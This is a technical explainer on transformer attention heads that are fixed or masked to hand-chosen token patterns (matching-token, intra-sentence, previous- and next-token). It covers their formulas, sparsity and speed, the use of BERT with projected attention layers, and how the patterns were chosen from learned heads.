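# Attention heads fixed or masked to hand-chosen token patterns

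## What is an attention head, and what does it mean to choose its pattern in advance?

An attention head is a component of the transformer, the kind of neural network used in today's large language models. For each word of a text, a head gathers information from other words, taking more from some than from others, and adds the result to the network's running description of that word. An ordinary head calculates how much to take from each word, using the text itself and numbers set during training. Since about 2018, researchers have also tried heads that instead follow the same hand-written rule on every text, such as "each word reads only from the word before it". The approach is attractive partly because it saves computation and partly because someone can state in one line, before the model has processed any text, where such a head gets its information.

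### Tokens and layers

Transformers work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens mostly line up with words, but in other languages the pieces tend to be smaller. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of a paper by Einstein. Words that differ only in capitalization, such as "The" and "the", may also be different tokens.

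The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The first transformer, described in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), used 512 numbers per token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In an earlier draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) say the stack usually has 12 to 96 layers, or more.

Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part processes each token's vector separately, so only the attention part can move information between tokens. Both parts add their output to the token's vector instead of overwriting it. A vector that starts out representing the token "bank" can therefore gain, layer by layer, the information that "pond" appeared earlier in the sentence.

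### One head, step by step

An attention head has three trained matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. In the three-token text "The photo hung", the head multiplies each token's vector by each matrix, which gives every token three shorter vectors called a query, a key and a value (64 numbers each in the first transformer). *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a mathematical monograph, describes the query as what a position seeks, the key as what a position offers, and the value as the information passed on.

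To update "hung", the head compares the query of "hung" with the key of each token. It multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. This dot product is the score, and it is large when the query and key point in similar directions. Suppose the scores are 0 for "The", 2 for "photo" and 1 for "hung" itself.

A function called softmax turns the scores into weights. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total. Here the three exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, the total is 11.11, and the weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. Softmax weights always sum to 1. Finally, the head multiplies each token's value vector by that token's weight and adds the three results, so about two thirds of what "hung" receives comes from "photo".

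The model does this for all tokens at once. It stacks the queries as the rows of a matrix $Q$, the keys as the rows of $K$ and the values as the rows of $V$, and the whole calculation becomes one line:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The head multiplies the queries by the keys to get a table of scores, one for every pair of tokens. It divides each score by the square root of $d$, the length of the query and key vectors, then turns each row of the table into weights that sum to 1. This table of weights is the attention matrix. The head uses the weights to average the values, so row $i$, column $j$ holds the share of token $i$'s new information that comes from token $j$.

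Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing too large. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$, so with $d=64$ a typical score is around 8 or −8. The exponentials of 8 and −8 differ by a factor of almost nine million, so nearly all the weight goes to one token. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust the network, then become too small to be useful. Dividing by $\sqrt{64}=8$ brings the typical size of a score back to about 1.

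The attention formula doesn't use word order, so shuffling the tokens gives the same output vectors, shuffled the same way. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a vector encoding position to each token's vector. They built these vectors from sines and cosines of different wavelengths, which they hoped would make it easy for heads to learn rules like "three tokens back". A learned head has to work out such a rule through its queries and keys, whereas a hand-written rule can refer to positions directly.

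An attention head computes one score for every pair of tokens, so a text of 1,000 tokens needs a million scores per head, and doubling the length quadruples the work. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) suggested reducing this by letting each token read only from a fixed-size neighbourhood around it, but left testing the idea to future work.

### Where a head reads and what it carries

The formula divides a head into two parts. The queries and keys produce the attention matrix, which determines where each token reads from. The values determine what the head carries from there. After the averaging, one more trained matrix, the output projection $W_O$, converts the result back to the full length of 512 numbers so that the layer can add it to the token's vector. Writing $A_{ij}$ for an entry of the attention matrix and $x_j$ for the vector of token $j$, the head's output for token $i$ is

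$$h(x)_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,x_j$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use this form to point out that which tokens a head moves information from is "completely separable" from what it reads there and how it writes that information. They call the first part the QK circuit (query and key) and the second the OV circuit (output and value). Below, "value path" means $W_V$ and $W_O$ together.

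They add a thought experiment that comes close to a fixed head. A small model with one attention layer and no feed-forward parts processes some text, and every attention matrix is recorded. The model then processes the same text again, using the recorded matrices instead of computing new ones. In this second run, the model's output is a linear function of the input tokens, which makes it far easier to analyse. A fixed head always works as in the second run, except that a rule supplies its matrix, so no first run is needed. Its value path is still trained as usual.

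### Several heads, two directions, and masks

A layer contains several heads that run in parallel, each with its own matrices. The first transformer had eight per layer. With a single head, all the information a token receives goes through one weighted average, while eight heads allow eight different averages. Each of the eight works with vectors of 64 numbers instead of 512, so together they take about as much computation as one full-sized head. The model joins the eight results end to end and applies the output projection. Elhage and colleagues show that this is mathematically the same as giving each head its own output matrix and adding the results, so one can replace or remove a single head without changing the others in that layer.

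The first transformer was a translation system with an encoder and a decoder, each with six layers. The encoder processes the source sentence, and each token can read from every token in that sentence, including later ones. The decoder produces the translation one token at a time, and within the translation each token can read only from itself and earlier tokens. The decoder also has heads that take their queries from the translation so far and their keys and values from the encoder's output for the source sentence.

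Later models often keep only one half. BERT, which researchers have used for many of the experiments with hand-chosen patterns, has only an encoder. Models that generate text from left to right usually have only a decoder, and Jurafsky and Martin call them the most common language models in use today.

The restriction to earlier tokens comes from a mask. A mask is a table of the same shape as the table of scores, with 0 for every permitted connection and minus infinity for every forbidden one. The model adds it to the scores before the softmax. Since *e* to the power of minus infinity is 0, a forbidden token gets a weight of exactly 0, and the permitted tokens share the full weight of 1 among themselves. Without a mask, training a decoder to predict the next token would be pointless, because the answer would be there to read. (A "masked language model" such as BERT is something else. There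 the word refers to training in which the model has to guess a hidden word of the text.)

Nothing obliges a mask to express time order. Any rule about which token may read from which can go into the table, and that is how researchers hold a head to a pattern and still let it compute weights. The row for "hung" from the example above shows the difference between the kinds of head:

| Head | Weight on "The" | Weight on "photo" | Weight on "hung" |
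|---|---|---|---|
| Learned head | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Masked head, with a rule that no token reads from itself | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Fixed head, with a rule that each token reads from the one before | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The masked head still gives "photo" 7.39 times as much attention as "The", the same ratio as in the learned head. Masking removes one token and leaves the ratios among the others unchanged. The fixed head doesn't use the query or key of "hung", so the row would be the same even if the scores were different.

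### Explaining a head afterwards, or building one to a rule

Most research on what heads do starts from a trained model. Elhage and colleagues compare their work to trying to turn a compiled program back into readable source code. Other researchers train small classifiers on a model's internal vectors to find out whether they contain, say, grammatical information, or test how the model responds to controlled changes in its input. These methods leave the model unchanged, and none guarantees a description that a person can use. For a model with one attention layer and no other layers, Elhage and colleagues could account for every parameter, but one of the resulting tables had about 2.5 billion entries, which they conceded was far too much to hold in one's head.

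Choosing a pattern in advance means writing a short description first and making the head conform to it. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Human Guided Exploitation of Interpretable Attention Patterns in Summarization and Topic Segmentation*, present this as making interpretability "an inherent attribute" of the model, in contrast with probing it later. They still began by looking for patterns in a trained model, then built the ones they found into new heads. The drawback of a fixed rule is that it may be a poor one for the task, and training cannot change it. The rule also fixes only the attention matrix. Training still sets the value path, so knowing which tokens a head attends to is not enough to know what it does.

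### Four patterns in one sentence

Li and colleagues require a pattern to be a predicate, meaning a yes-or-no rule about a reading token and a candidate source token. Four such rules recur in the experiments. The second "photo" in the sentence "The photo hung beside a photo of the harbour.", placed in the middle of a longer news article, can illustrate them.

- Under the matching-token pattern, it reads only from occurrences of "photo", here the earlier one and itself, along with any others in the article.
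- Under the intra-sentence pattern, it may read from anything between "The" and the full stop, and from nothing in the sentences around it. Where the task is to judge whether a topic changes at a given point, the rule confines each token to its own side of that point.
- Under the previous-token pattern, it reads only from "a".
- Under the next-token pattern, it reads only from "of".

The last two rules leave exactly one source, which must get a weight of 1, so the head has no weights to compute. The first two can leave many sources, which a masked head can still weigh against one another. The next-token pattern is possible only in an encoder, because a decoder's mask prevents tokens from reading ahead. For the same reason, the matching-token pattern in a decoder lets the second "photo" read from the first, but not the reverse. Researchers have also tried other rules, including ones based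 on wider windows of positions, grammatical links within the sentence, and word rarity.

### How the experiments keep score

Whether a hand-chosen pattern helps or hurts depends on the task, and the experiments use four measures.

- BLEU scores translations. It counts how many of the translation's sequences of one to four words also occur in human reference translations, averages the four proportions, and applies a penalty if the translation is too short. Higher is better. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, found a correlation of 0.99 with the ratings of English-speaking judges on a set of Chinese–English translations. Papers usually multiply the score by 100; the 2017 transformer reached 28.4 on a standard English–German test and beat the previous best by more than 2 points.
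- ROUGE scores summaries. As Lin, in *ROUGE*, defines it, it counts the words, word sequences and word pairs that a machine's summary shares with summaries by people. Higher is better.
- F1 scores decisions such as "a new topic starts here". It combines precision $P$ (the share of the announced boundaries that are real) with recall $R$ (the share of the real boundaries that the model found) as $2PR/(P+R)$. Higher is better, with a maximum of 1. A precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5 give 0.62, which is below their plain average, because F1 leans towards the weaker of the two.
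- Perplexity scores language models on text outside their training data. The lecture notes *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* define it as 2 to the power of the average of $-\log_2 p$ per word, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the text. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Lower is better.

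## How is a head fixed or masked to a chosen pattern?

Everything an attention head reads depends on its table of scores, so that table is the natural place to impose a rule. Li and colleagues describe two ways of doing it. Fixing discards the learned scores and puts a matrix derived from the rule in their place. Masking keeps the learned scores and adds a second matrix to them. For a text $X$ and a predicate $P$, the two operations are

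$$\text{FixAttn}(V,X)=\text{softmax}\big(F^{(P)}(X)\big)V$$

$$\text{MaskAttn}(Q,K,V,X)=\text{softmax}\big(M^{(P)}(X)+QK^{T}\big)V$$

Both $F$ and $M$ have one row and one column per token. $M$ is a mask like the one that stops a decoder from reading ahead, with 0 where the predicate permits the pair and minus infinity where it doesn't. (Li and colleagues leave out the usual division by $\sqrt{d}$. That makes no difference to the mask, since 0 and minus infinity stay the same whatever positive number divides them.)

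### Four rules on eight tokens

The text "The cat sat . The dog slept ." has eight tokens, counting the full stops, so a head's attention matrix for it has 64 entries. It is easiest to write each pattern first as a table of ones and zeros, where a 1 in row $i$, column $j$ means that token $i$ may read from token $j$. For the matching-token pattern, Li and colleagues use

$$M^{\text{match}}_{ij}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_i=x_j \text{ or } \text{freq}(x_i)=1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

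where $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $\text{freq}(x_i)$ is the number of times it occurs in the text. The intra-sentence matrix has a 1 wherever tokens $i$ and $j$ lie in the same sentence. For the example, the two matrices are

$$M^{\text{match}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0&1&0&0&0\\1&1&1&1&1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1&1&1&1&1\\0&0&0&1&0&0&0&1\\1&0&0&0&1&0&0&0\\1&1&1&1&1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1&1&1&1&1\\0&0&0&1&0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad M^{\text{sent}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1&0&0&0&0\\1&1&1&1&0&0&0&0\\1&1&1&1&0&0&0&0\\1&1&1&1&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&1&1&1&1\\0&0&0&0&1&1&1&1\\0&0&0&0&1&1&1&1\\0&0&0&0&1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

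The previous-token matrix has a 1 only where $j=i-1$, and the next-token matrix only where $j=i+1$:

$$F^{\text{prev}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0&0&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0&0&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&1&0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&1&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&1&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0&1&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad F^{\text{next}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&1&0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&1&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&1&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0&1&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&0&0&0&0&1\\0&0&0&0&0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

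Counting the ones gives the sparsity ratio, the share of entries that a pattern rules out.

| Pattern | Permitted entries (of 64) | Sparsity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Matching-token | 40 | 0.375 |
| Intra-sentence | 32 | 0.5 |
| Previous-token | 7 | 0.89 |
| Next-token | 7 | 0.89 |

Li and colleagues describe a repeated token as reading only from its *other* occurrences, but their formula also lets it read from itself, and the count of 40 follows the formula. Barring a repeated token from itself would leave 36 entries and a ratio of 0.44. This difference probably matters little. In *SparseBERT*, Shi, Gao and colleagues (2021) trained a BERT in which no token could read from itself, and it averaged 80.3 on a standard set of language-understanding tests, against 79.7 for their ordinary BERT. They think this works because each layer adds its output to the token's existing vector, so the token's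 own information gets through anyway.

### Tokens that occur only once

The condition $\text{freq}(x_i)=1$ exempts every token that has no match. The token "cat" may therefore read from all eight tokens, with weights computed from queries and keys as in an ordinary learned head. Without the exemption, "cat" could read only from itself, and the head would give it no new information.

Four of the eight tokens in the example are exempt, and they account for 32 of the 40 permitted entries. In a longer text, the sparsity ratio of this pattern is a little below the share of tokens that have a repeat, because an exempt token's row has no masked entries and a repeated token's row is usually almost entirely masked. Common words and punctuation nearly always repeat, so the exempt tokens tend to be rarer words, which often carry much of the content. The pattern of a matching-token head doesn't determine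 where exempt tokens attend, so for those tokens Li and colleagues overstate the case when they write that with patterns in place "we know with certainty" what each such head encodes.

### One row before and after masking

The second "The" in the example (token 5) shows what the operations do to one row. The scores in the table are invented, and the weights are rounded.

| | The (1) | cat (2) | sat (3) | . (4) | The (5) | dog (6) | slept (7) | . (8) |
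|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Learned head | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Masked, matching-token | 0.73 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Masked, intra-sentence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Fixed, previous-token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed, next-token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

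The learned head gives more than half of its attention to "dog". The matching-token mask removes "dog" and five other tokens, which together had 74% of the weight, so the two occurrences of "The" split all of the attention.

Shi and colleagues say they add the mask before the softmax so that the remaining weights still add up to 1. Multiplying the unwanted weights by 0 after the softmax would leave 0.19 and 0.07, which add up to 0.26, and the head would deliver its information at about a quarter of normal strength.

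### Why ones and zeros are not enough

Li and colleagues print their matrices with ones and zeros, but their fixing formula puts $F$ straight into a softmax. Taken literally, that doesn't produce the intended head. The softmax turns a score of 1 into $e$ and a score of 0 into 1, so in the eight-token example the chosen token gets $e/(e+7)$, or 28% of the weight, and each of the other seven gets 10%. In a text of 512 tokens, the chosen one gets

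$$\frac{e}{e+511}\approx 0.5\%$$

and every other token about 0.2%. Such a "previous-token head" would really take a nearly even average of the whole text.

The masking formula has the same problem if someone adds the printed ones and zeros to the scores. Adding 1 to a score only multiplies that token's weight by $e$ relative to the tokens that get 0. In the row above, the two occurrences of "The" together would go from 26% to 49% of the weight, and "dog" would still get over a third.

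A table of ones and zeros can set a head's pattern in two ways. One is to replace every 1 with 0 and every 0 with minus infinity, then add the table to the attention scores before the softmax. The other is to skip the softmax and use the ones and zeros directly as attention weights. *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann, 2020) uses the second method, giving the chosen position a weight of 1.0 without computing any scores.

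The choice also affects the first token, which has no predecessor. Its row in $F^{\text{prev}}$ is all zeros, as is the last row of $F^{\text{next}}$. If the program translates these zeros into minus infinity, every exponential in the row is 0 and the softmax divides 0 by 0, producing an invalid number that spreads to other tokens in later layers. If the program uses a finite negative number such as −10,000 instead, all the scores in the row are equal, and the first token receives an even average of the whole text. If the program uses the zeros directly as weights, the head adds nothing to the first token.

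Raganato and colleagues' formula has the last of these effects. Li and colleagues give no rule for this case. In BERT-style models, it usually affects the special marker that BERT places at the start of every text rather than an actual word. Still, a careful implementation needs an explicit rule, for example that the first token reads from itself.

### What training can still change

The value matrix and output projection are trained whether a head is fixed or masked, but the query and key matrices are trained only if it is masked. In a head the size of the original transformer's, each of these four matrices has 512 × 64 = 32,768 parameters, counting only the head's share of the output projection, so fixing a head halves its trainable parameters.

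The parameter counts that Raganato and colleagues report are consistent with this calculation. Their English–German translation model had 91.7 million parameters with all heads learned and 88.9 million with seven of the eight heads fixed in each of six encoder layers, a difference of about 2.8 million. Fixing those 42 heads should save 42 × 65,536 parameters, or about 2.75 million.

Under masking, queries and keys learn only from the permitted pairs. A forbidden pair has a weight of 0 whatever its score, so training gets no signal from it. If a rule leaves a single source, its weight is always 1, so the queries and keys get no signal at all and take up memory and computing time without affecting the output. For this reason Li and colleagues fix the previous-token and next-token patterns, noting that this has the same effect as masking but uses less memory and computing time.

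Fixing a head works less well when the rule permits many sources, because someone then has to choose the weights by hand. If the weights were equal, an intra-sentence head would give every token in a sentence the same average, and a matching-token head would give each of 40 occurrences of "the" a weight of 1/40. A fixed head also could not exempt tokens that occur only once, because it has no learned scores to use instead.

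A fixed head can also give tokens unequal weights. One of the fixed heads of Raganato and colleagues attends to every token at least two places back, with weights proportional to the cube of the token's position. For the second "The" in the example, those tokens are "The", "cat" and "sat", with cubes 1, 8 and 27 and weights 0.03, 0.22 and 0.75. Such a head favours nearby words in every text, even where a distant one matters more. Li and colleagues recommend masking for patterns with many permitted tokens and fixing for patterns with few, though they found very similar improvements from the two methods.

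"Fixed" here means that the rule stays the same, though the matrix can differ from text to text. The two positional matrices depend only on the number of tokens, so a program can build them once and reuse them. The matching-token matrix depends on the words, and the intra-sentence matrix depends on where the sentences end, so the program must rebuild both for every text.

### The same heads in every layer

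Li and colleagues trained new models with six layers and eight or twelve heads per layer. In every layer, they assigned one head to each pattern and left the remaining heads learned. They also tried models with more patterned heads. Filling all eight heads takes two heads per pattern, and filling all twelve takes three. They did not search for the best layer for each pattern. Raganato and colleagues also repeated their fixed heads in every encoder layer.

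Repeating a narrow rule in successive layers extends its reach. In the first layer, the previous-token head moves some information from "dog" to "slept". In the second layer it reads from "dog" again, but by then the vector of "dog" also contains some information from "The". After six layers, previous-token heads alone can carry information across six positions.

In a model where every head follows a pattern, information can move between sentences in only a few ways. The intra-sentence heads never move it across, and the positional heads do so only at the edges, for example from the first full stop to the second "The". Everything else goes through the matching-token heads, either between repeated tokens or through the exemption, which lets "dog" read directly from "cat" because "dog" occurs once.

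### Sparsity and actual speed

Shi and colleagues define the sparsity ratio as

$$\rho = 1-\frac{|M|}{n^2}$$

where $|M|$ is the number of permitted entries and $n$ the number of tokens. The four patterns behave differently as texts get longer. A positional pattern permits $n-1$ entries, so its ratio is 0.89 for eight tokens and 0.998 for 512. The intra-sentence ratio depends on the number of sentences and reaches 0.95 for a text of 20 equally long ones. In topic segmentation, where Li and colleagues show the model 128 tokens on each side of a possible boundary, it stays at 0.5.

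Li and colleagues compute the ratio for a whole model by averaging it over all heads, counting each learned head as 0. The ratio is 0.43 with patterns in four of eight heads and 0.86 with patterns in all eight. The positional heads rule out nearly all positions in texts of this length, so the matching-token and intra-sentence heads must average about 0.72.

If a program computes only the permitted entries, the work falls from $n^2$ to $(1-\rho)n^2$, so a ratio of 0.86 leaves 14% of the work. This saving applies only to the scores and the weighted averages, not to the feed-forward parts of the model. A program that follows the masking formula literally doesn't get the saving, because it computes the full table of scores, $QK^T$, then adds the mask and discards most of the results. It does slightly more work than it would without a mask.

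Skipping the forbidden entries is hard because graphics processors are fast at large, regular blocks of arithmetic. Dong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Flex Attention*, point out that checking each entry before computing it takes too long, while storing a full table of permissions takes too much memory. Their FlexAttention software divides the score table into blocks of 128 × 128 entries by default and skips a block only if the rule forbids every entry in it. If the rule forbids only some of the entries, the software computes the whole block and then applies the mask.

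That removes much of the advantage for texts as long as those Li and colleagues used. A table for 512 tokens has only 16 such blocks. The previous-token pattern permits 511 entries, but they touch seven blocks, so the program still computes 44% of the table. If no sentence is longer than 128 tokens, the intra-sentence pattern touches up to ten blocks. The matching-token pattern will usually touch all 16, because any 128 tokens almost certainly include one that occurs only once in the text, and its row permits every column. Blocks help far more in long texts. With 8,192 tokens, the previous-token pattern touches 127 of 4,096 blocks.

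A program can apply positional patterns without computing attention scores. For example, a previous-token head gives each token the value vector of the token before it, so the program can shift the table of value vectors down by one row.

Suitable software does matter for the intra-sentence pattern, however. FlexAttention lets a user write a mask as a short function of two positions. In one example from Dong and colleagues, the function permits a pair of tokens if both have the same document number, which separates texts packed into one sequence. The intra-sentence rule has the same form, with sentence numbers in place of document numbers. With ordinary software, which loads a full table of permissions, training with the document rule became 25% slower as sequences grew from about 2,000 to 8,000 tokens. FlexAttention, which needs only the document numbers and a small table of blocks, avoided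 the slowdown.

Software of this kind is now in regular use, and *Block Diffusion* (2025) reports a gain of about 15% in a model's forward pass from switching to it. But it has limits for heads with hand-chosen patterns. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes storing a single block table for all heads and texts, which works only if they share one pattern. A layer that gives each head a different pattern can't do this, and two of the four patterns also differ between texts. *Flashlight* (2025), a newer compiler, accepts more kinds of attention rules than FlexAttention, including ones that depend on the data, but its developers list skipping blocks as future work.

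### Adding patterned heads to a pretrained model

The methods so far assume a new model that trains with its patterns from the start. In a pretrained model such as BERT, overwriting a head would remove something the later layers rely on. Li and colleagues therefore leave BERT's own heads as they are and add new ones beside them, using projected attention layers (PALs).

Stickland and Murray (2019), in *BERT and PALs*, invented these layers for another purpose. They wanted a single BERT to handle eight language tasks, with only a small set of extra parameters for each task. A PAL works in three steps:

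1. A matrix $V^E$ shrinks each token's vector from BERT's 768 numbers to 204.
2. A small attention layer, $g$, moves information between the tokens in this reduced form.
3. A matrix $V^D$ expands each result back to 768 numbers.

The model adds this output to what the ordinary BERT layer produces from the same input:

$$h^{l+1}=\text{LN}\big(h^l+\text{SA}(h^l)+V^D g(V^E h^l)\big)$$

Here $h^l$ is a token's vector entering layer $l$, SA is BERT's own attention and feed-forward computation, and LN is layer normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size. If the PAL outputs zeros, the original BERT remains, so training can use the addition as much or as little as it helps. Stickland and Murray also tried placing the extra part after the BERT layer instead of alongside it, which was consistently much worse in early tests.

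They kept the PALs small by using the same $V^E$ and $V^D$ in all twelve layers, so only the small attention layers differ. Each task then adds about 1.8 million parameters to BERT's 110 million. They mention that inspecting the attention inside a PAL could show which words a task depends on, but they didn't pursue the idea.

Li and colleagues choose in advance which tokens the added heads can attend to. Their PALs use 256-dimensional vectors split into four heads of 64, one each for the matching-token, intra-sentence, previous-token and next-token patterns. They add a PAL to each of BERT's twelve layers, so every layer has twelve learned heads and four patterned ones. Extra parameters alone could improve the model, so they also train a version with the same PALs but no patterns to isolate the effect of the patterns. This arrangement can't save computation compared with plain BERT, because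 all of BERT's own heads still run in full.

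## Where do the patterns come from?

Li and colleagues built new heads with patterns that BERT's ordinary heads had developed during training. Three papers from 2019 had already described most of these patterns.

### What researchers saw in learned heads by 2019

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied translation encoders with six layers of eight heads. They called a head positional if its largest weight fell on the same neighbour, either the token before or the token after, at least 90% of the time. They called a head syntactic if its largest weight found a particular grammatical partner clearly more often than a rule that always chose the most common distance. One head found a verb's direct object 78% of the time, compared with 41% for the rule. Every model also had a first-layer head that pointed to the rarest words. In film subtitles, it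 picked the rarest token in 66% of the sentences that had a token outside the 500 most common.

Voita and colleagues found that most encoder heads were dispensable. They attached a switch to each head and continued training with a penalty for every switch that stayed on. On one English–Russian dataset, ten heads were enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model, and the positional and syntactic heads were the last to be pruned. The other heads may still help during training. The whole translation system, with 144 heads, scored 29.6 BLEU. After pruning to 26 heads it scored 28.90, while a system that started out with the same 26 heads scored only 28.41.

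Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Of its 144 heads, four put more than half of their attention on the previous token and five put more than half on the next one. Much of the rest went to the separator, a marker that BERT places at the end of each text. In layers 6 to 10 the separator received over half of all attention, compared with about 1/64 if attention were spread evenly. Clark and colleagues suspected that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to do. For example, in one head that links direct objects to their verbs, words other than nouns mostly attended to the separator. They also calculated that, from layer 5 onwards, the amount of attention on the separator has very little effect on BERT's predictions.

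Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, sorted BERT's attention matrices by shape. Vertical stripes come from attention to special markers, diagonals from attention to neighbouring tokens, and square blocks from tokens that attend only within their own sentence. Some matrices mix stripes and diagonals. The rest, which they call heterogeneous, made up 32% to 61% of the matrices, depending on the task. Two heads that mattered for comparing pairs of sentences gave high weights to words that occurred in both sentences, a pattern close to the matching-token one.

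They also showed why a recognisable pattern is not enough reason to copy a head. Two heads linked words that play related roles in a situation, such as "he" and "agitated" in "He was becoming agitated", but disabling either one did not reduce accuracy on any of the tasks. The heads that seemed to link verbs with their subjects were the ones with diagonal matrices. English often puts a verb next to its subject, so you can't tell from the matrix alone whether such a head follows grammar or position.

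### How Li and colleagues chose their patterns

Li and colleagues started with two BERT models, each already trained on its own task. One picks sentences from a news article to form a summary, and the other judges whether the topic changes at a given point in a text. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Score the importance of every head. They estimate it from the gradient of the model's error with respect to the head's parameters. This approximates the effect of removing a head, so nobody has to remove all 144 one by one.
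2. Inspect the three highest-scoring heads in each layer. For each task, they looked at the attention weights on five randomly chosen validation texts, and at fewer than half of the tokens in each. This took under an hour per task.
3. State what the heads seem to do as a predicate.
4. Measure how much of each head's attention satisfies the predicate on the whole validation set. They call the result global relevance.
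5. Keep the pattern if at least one head scores more than three standard deviations above the average of all heads.

The matching-token, intra-sentence and positional patterns passed, and over half of the important heads in both tasks followed one of them. Positional heads were in the lower layers, and intra-sentence heads were mostly in the middle and upper layers.

The validation set helps filter out patterns that only seemed to exist in the five texts, but it doesn't help find patterns that those texts didn't show. Li and colleagues say that measuring how many patterns such a short search misses would take extensive user studies. The gradient score is also a rough guide, because it estimates the effect of removing a head, which is a large change, by extrapolating from very small ones.

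The patterns were stable when Li and colleagues trained the summarization model with three different random seeds. But all three runs started from the same pretrained BERT, so this mainly shows that training for the task changes BERT's attention very little. Models trained from scratch can differ much more. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained the same small model six times to retrieve a code word from earlier in a text. In one run the responsible heads were all in the first layer, and in the other five the most prominent heads were in the last three layers. Li and colleagues partly avoid this problem by putting every pattern in every layer.

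### Calculating global relevance

For a predicate $P$ and a head $h$, global relevance is

$$\text{GR}(P,h)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\alpha_{ij}^{(x,h)}\,\mathbb{1}[P(x_i,x_j)]$$

where $X$ is the set of validation texts, $|x|$ is the number of tokens in text $x$, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$. The last factor is 1 if the predicate holds for the pair and 0 if it doesn't. For each token, the formula adds up the weights on sources that satisfy the predicate. It then averages these sums over the tokens of a text, and the results over all texts.

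In the example "The cat sat . The dog slept .", the learned head from the previous section attends from the second "The" with a weight of 0.19 on the first "The", 0.07 on the second "The" and 0.52 on "dog". Its share for the matching-token predicate is therefore 0.19 + 0.07 = 0.26. For the intra-sentence predicate it is 0.69, the total weight on the four tokens of the second sentence. The table gives the average share over all eight tokens for four invented heads.

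| Invented head | Matching-token | Intra-sentence | Previous-token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the token's other occurrence, or evenly from all tokens if there is none | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Reads only the current token | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Reads evenly from all tokens | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Reads the token before (the first token reads itself) | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

### Where the measure misleads

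A head that follows the matching-token pattern perfectly scores 0.50 here, and so does a head that attends only to the current token, because every token matches itself. This tie probably did little harm in BERT, where Clark and colleagues found that most heads put little attention on the current token. It could be misleading in other models. Xu ranked the heads of a GPT-2-style model by how specialised they were, and 14 of the top 30 attended mainly to the current token.

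The perfect head scores only 0.50 because some tokens occur only once. Li and colleagues' predicate is false for these tokens, so they add nothing to the sum, but the formula still divides by the number of all tokens. The highest possible score is therefore the share of tokens that repeat, which varies between texts. The matching-token mask exempts tokens that occur once. The perfect head would score 1 and the self-reading head 0 if the formula excluded each token's weight on itself and averaged only over repeated tokens.

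The intra-sentence scores have a different weakness. A head that has learned nothing and spreads its attention evenly gets a score equal to the share of token pairs that the predicate permits, or one minus the sparsity ratio. That score is only 0.05 for an article of 20 equally long sentences, but 0.5 in topic segmentation. Heads that attend to nearby tokens also score highly, even if their attention doesn't depend on sentence boundaries. The previous-token head in the table gets 0.88 on both the intra-sentence and the previous-token predicate.

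Comparing each head with the average of all heads removes much of this baseline, since the average includes it too. But a pattern can still pass the three-standard-deviation rule by luck. If the scores of 144 heads were independent and followed a bell curve, at least one would pass about 18% of the time. The rule can also reject patterns that many heads follow. If some of the 144 heads score 1 on a predicate and the rest score 0, the pattern passes when 14 heads score 1 but fails when 15 do, because those heads are then less than three standard deviations above the average.

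Xu compares attention with an even spread directly. Selectivity, as Xu defines it, is

$$\text{sel}=\frac{\text{attention to the target positions}}{1/(T-k)}$$

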